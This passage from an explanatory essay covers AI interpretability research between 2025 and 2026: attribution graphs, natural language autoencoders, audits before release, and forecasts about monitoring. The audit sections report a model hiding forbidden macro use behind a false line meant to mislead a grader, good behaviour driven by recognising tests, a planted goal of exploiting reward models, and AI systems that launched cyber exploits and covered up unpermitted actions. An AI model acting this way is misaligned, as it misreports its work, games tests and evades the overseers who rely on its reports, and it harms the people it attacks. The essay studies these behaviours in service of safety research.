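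Better tools could reduce these problems, but Batson doesn't expect them to make the explanations simple. He said on What's Your Problem? that if something is complicated, "all the good explanations are complicated". His comparison was the immune system, which involves about two thousand genes and 150 cell types. He thinks the obstacles are the quality of the microscope and people's ability to make sense of what it shows. A perfect replacement model would remove only the first obstacle, though AI systems might help with the second.

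### Bananas and beliefs

Another difficulty comes from a finding that Batson discussed with Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review in January 2026. Claude uses one mechanism to say that bananas are yellow and another to confirm that the statement "bananas are yellow" is true, although one might expect both answers to come from a single stored belief.

This complicates a natural plan for catching a model's lies, which is to find what it believes and compare that with what it writes. If two mechanisms can produce an answer, they can produce different answers, and then it isn't clear which one reflects the model's belief. The contradiction might look like a lie even if there was no intent to deceive. Finding the mechanism used to judge whether statements are true also may not reveal what the model will write in answer to an open question.

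Batson described something similar in the lecture. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When asked if it was sure, it said it wasn't. Claude recognised the name, which suppressed its default refusal, and then produced a plausible title. By the follow-up question, Karpathy's name and the title were already in the text, so the model could check whether they belonged together. Neither answer has to be a lie, even though they contradict each other.

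Looking for beliefs is still worthwhile after the banana finding, because two mechanisms trained on the same text may give matching answers nearly all the time. But researchers who claim to have found a model's belief should test it in several ways, by having the model state the fact, judge whether it is true and act on it. If the results match, it is useful to summarize them as a belief. If they don't, a lie detector built on only one of the mechanisms would give false alarms or miss real lies.

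### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that auditors trace a model's answers and find no sign of deception. How much safer should they think the model is? That depends on how likely they would have been to find deception if it were there. Let *p* be the probability, before the audit, that the model is deceptive, and let *d* be the chance that the audit detects a deceptive model. If the audit never raises a false alarm, then after a clean result

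$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

A model with a hypothetical 10% chance of being deceptive still has a 7.7% chance after passing an audit that catches a quarter of deceptive models. If the audit catches 95%, the chance falls to about 0.6%. The *Biology* paper's figure of a quarter measures coverage, not detection, and the real detection rate could be higher or lower. Until someone measures that rate, a clean result can't justify much confidence.

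More tracing helps only if the failures are unrelated. If each graph had an independent one-in-four chance of revealing the deception, ten graphs would reveal it 94% of the time. But if the deception depends on attention, all ten graphs could fail to reveal it for the same reason.

Batson's reply to such worries is that "you don't have to understand everything" to make a difference. The host of What's Your Problem? had mentioned an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that interpretability might take another five or ten years and arrive too late. Batson answered that researchers with only partial understanding can settle coarse but important questions, such as what approach a model is taking or who it thinks the user is. The host compared this to doctors, who can do a lot without understanding everything about the body, and Batson agreed.

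The reply is convincing when researchers find something. They could see Claude use the hint without understanding all of its arithmetic, and an unexplained error node elsewhere in the graph doesn't invalidate that finding. The reply is less convincing when they find nothing, because even for a coarse question, that result is weak evidence unless the method would probably have detected what they were looking for.

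Coarse questions are at least easier to turn into tests. Batson and colleagues note that once researchers have a hypothesis, they may be able to check it with simpler tools, such as a linear probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. Researchers could run a probe on models deliberately trained to deceive and count how many it catches to estimate *d* for that kind of deception. They would still have to show that the result holds for models that became deceptive without being deliberately trained to.

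Auditors would also have to ask the right coarse question. The graph of the hint case shows which approach Claude took on one prompt, but to rely on the model, an auditor needs to know when it would take that approach again. That may depend on the attention patterns, which the method doesn't explain.

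## Mid-2025 to December 2026: whether the methods can keep pace

In *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*, published on March 27, 2025, the same day as the tracing papers, Kahn (2025) reported Batson's forecast that "in another year or two" we would know more about how models think than about how people think, because "we can just do all the experiments we want". Batson's team routinely switches off one concept in Claude and has it finish the same sentence again, which nobody can do with a person.

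The forecast has a deadline, between March 2026 and March 2027, but no measure for judging whether it came true. Kahn's article suggests one that matters for safety, which is whether people know enough about models to predict their failures. People can't see inside each other's heads, but they think alike enough that their mistakes fall into familiar patterns, whereas a model can fail in ways that a person almost never would.

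In April 2025, Amodei's essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which the host of *What's Your Problem?* raised with Batson, described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Amodei wanted a "brain scan" that would very probably find faults such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it further to correct any faults, and scan it again. Anthropic aimed to reach the point where interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also bet strongly that it would reliably diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years. But he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

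The two dates for interpretability are consistent only if the 2027 goal was about weaker models. If the later date is right, the tools could arrive three to nine years after the systems that need them. Amodei hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use for interpretability, but even the whole lead would be shorter than that gap.

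Models could also help close the gap by doing some of the reading. When Batson looked up where else Claude used its feature for adding 6 and 9, he couldn't make sense of the examples, so he gave them to Claude and asked what he was looking at. If models can do this well, progress in AI speeds up interpretability too. But researchers then have to check the model's work.

### Google DeepMind changes course

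Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind concluded that complete explanations were the wrong target for its work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) argued that rapid AI progress had created new problems and opportunities. They also argued that the field's useful results had all come from very incomplete understanding, while near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach.

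Their main evidence came from their own work on sparse autoencoders, the networks behind Anthropic's feature dictionaries. They spent much of 2024 on this work and measured progress by how accurately a dictionary reconstructed a model's activity with a given number of active features. Looking back, they could not say how small the error had to be before a dictionary became useful for a particular job, and nobody else knew either. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful but was unrealistic.

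The team learned more when it tested the dictionaries on specific tasks. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but it mostly didn't. Dictionaries also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model, although the team still found them useful for discovery. The team now recommends that each project have a proxy task, a measurable test where success would be evidence of progress towards the final goal.

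Their leading example of useful work came from Anthropic, where the rate of misbehaviour in alignment tests fell to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activity that represented this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran. Misbehaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. The correction was only partial, so the true rate might have been higher.

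This case supports Batson's view that partial understanding can be enough. The researchers needed to know which direction to subtract, but not how Claude recognised a test. Still, Batson gave Frazier and colleagues a reason to want a fuller understanding. People can chew willow bark for a headache without knowing why it works, but once chemists had identified the active compound, they could make aspirin without the trees, and then make other drugs. Nanda and colleagues write that ambitious work might succeed with more time and shouldn't stop, but they think their own approach is more promising.

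One reader of the post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. That is a good argument against funding only projects with a foreseeable payoff, but a weaker one against proxy tasks, since a researcher driven by curiosity also needs a way to check whether an explanation is right.

### Turning activity into text

In May 2026, Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained copies of Claude to describe Claude's internal activity in ordinary English, instead of using a fixed list of features. Batson is one of the paper's 20 authors.

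A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, has two parts. The verbalizer receives the list of numbers *h* from one layer of the model at one word and writes a short description *z*. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training minimises the average error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim AV(h)}\Big[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. If the reconstructor can recover *h* from the description alone, the description must contain much of the information in *h*. The researchers score this as the fraction of variance explained,

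$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\lVert h-\bar h\rVert_2^2}$$

which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activity and 1 if it is perfect.

Both parts start as copies of the model under study. At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received such numbers as input. The researchers therefore began by training both parts on another Claude model's summaries of the text up to the chosen word, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, which raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

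The objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so training could have produced a private code between the two parts. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

An NLA may be just another way of asking Claude about itself, which Batson had argued can't settle whether Claude is honest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out two differences, which they offer as reasons to expect honesty but not as proof of it. The verbalizer receives only the activity at one word, not the whole conversation, so it has less material for inventing a story. Its training also rewards it for capturing the activity, whether or not the description makes the model look good.

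NLA descriptions sometimes contain fabrications. In the rhyme about the carrot and the rabbit, one description quoted a line about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. The researchers found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring words. But they could establish this only for claims about the text, because they had no comparable way to check claims about what Claude is thinking. The same rules may not hold for those claims.

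The best evidence for those claims comes from interventions. In one experiment, the instructions to Claude Opus 4.6 revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user then asked for an odd number. Claude nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, though it appeared in the NLA descriptions. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the old and new versions back into numbers, and added the difference to Claude's activity. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit changed only what Claude had supposedly understood about the reward, which suggests that the description had captured something Claude was using. A similar edit to the rhyme, from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time.

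Batson drew a distinction for Frazier and colleagues between explanation and interpretation. If Serena Williams misses a shot, a commentator may explain that she was distracted. An interpretation, in Batson's sense, would follow her step, her knee and her muscles, and it would have to be mechanically correct. NLA text is closer to the commentator's explanation. It is quick to read and often informative, but it doesn't show how the model got from one step to the next.

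### Audits before release

Anthropic used NLAs in its safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker well before the answer began, and even before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found foreign-language prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated answers.

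In another case, the auditors rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions contained references to deception, but only at the word where Claude gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported this conclusion by showing that Claude had worked out the answer before it used the tool, then paid more attention to its own result than the tool's. The 2025 graphs took attention as given, so this was progress on one of the method's main gaps.

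Mythos Preview came closer to real deception. In one training task, it was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions presented the line as a way to mislead a grader, and none of this reasoning appeared in the model's written output. The script showed that the line was false, but the evidence that the model meant to mislead comes from the NLA.

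The auditors also measured how often Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. For each conversation, they took descriptions at 50 random words and counted the conversation if any description mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such unspoken suspicion in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, and on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations with users who had allowed training on their data. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, the measured suspicion stayed the same or fell, as expected if the method works.

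The method also missed cases. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, it detected Claude's suspicion of being tested less often than Claude stated that suspicion in writing, partly because 50 words are a small sample of a long answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the rates as useful for comparing tests, but not for estimating how often Claude believes it is being tested. Even so, the results weaken any safety case that rests on good behaviour in tests.

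### An audit with a known answer

Anthropic also tried NLAs on the model with the planted goal of pleasing reward models. Earlier successes in finding that goal had depended on the documents describing it, so this time the researchers trained the NLA on general text that did not include those documents.

The auditor was another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which questioned the target, read the descriptions and wrote a report. It succeeded if it showed that the target knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models. With an NLA and no access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without the NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. A dictionary built from general text had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that linked them.

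This answers part of the objection that the first audit was too easy. But the NLA started as a copy of the target model, which had learned from the documents. The researchers also chose a layer where earlier work had found the goal. NLAs at a later layer mentioned particular habits but not the reward models behind them, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to read.

The win rate gives a rough idea of how much evidence a clean audit provides. If a model had a 10% chance of hiding such a goal, a clean result at a 15% detection rate would lower that chance only to 8.6%. Repeating the audit would add little if the NLA reads the wrong layer each time. Auditors might do better at noticing that something is wrong, which is easier than naming the root cause.

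### The priorities of December 2026

Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had also changed direction. For years, its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey wrote the update, so it isn't evidence of Batson's own opinion.

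White-box monitoring, which watches a model's internal activity directly, is becoming more urgent, partly because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading a model's chain of thought is therefore becoming a weaker safeguard.

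The second reason is that there are now real incidents to explain. According to Lindsey, Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation led to the decision. Scheming requires a different response from confusion, and the model's actions alone may not show which occurred. The team also wants to predict how training will change a model's behaviour.

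Lindsey reported that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic now builds monitors on such tools and runs them on models in use, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The day before, the UK AI Security Institute's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) had also warned that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful could get worse as AI develops.

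Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks full understanding is closer than that. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that neurons in an early image model looked unreadable because of design flaws and weak tools, not superposition, as the field had believed. With ordinary design improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the model's last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. If so, they could study the original model and avoid the errors of an approximate copy.

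Some practical evidence supports it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that single neurons in open models detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Comparing each neuron with its counterpart in an earlier version of the model also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that later training had added. A developer can make that comparison, but an outside auditor may not have the earlier version.

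### Where the forecasts stand

Automation has advanced a lot since Batson asked Claude about a single feature. By May 2026, Claude models were writing the descriptions, running the audits and grading the reports. People still had to check the graders. Two of the NLA paper's authors marked 186 descriptions by hand for the work on hidden suspicion, and 22 audit reports for the planted goal. Reading a model's internals now takes much less effort, but the automated auditor still fails at least 85% of the time, so it can't yet replace a careful investigation.

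Anthropic has not reached Amodei's 2027 goal of reliably detecting most problems. Doing so would require a large improvement within about a year, even on a generous reading of the date. His longer bet, which runs to between 2030 and 2035, remains open. However, he based much of his optimism on early results with circuits, and Anthropic's team has since moved away from trying to explain whole models through circuits.

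Batson's forecast runs until March 2027. In August 2026, the abstract for a talk, *Interpretability* (Batson, 2026), reported that the team had found many "biological" and even "psychological" phenomena in models and had traced some of them to specific mathematical structures, but that "we lack a strong theory" of how data, design and training produce them. If the forecast was about what researchers can observe and change, it has probably come true, since they can now edit what Claude takes a reward to be and watch its answer change. It has not come true for predicting failures, since Anthropic learned that Claude would answer in Russian, or add a false line to a script, only after Claude had done it.
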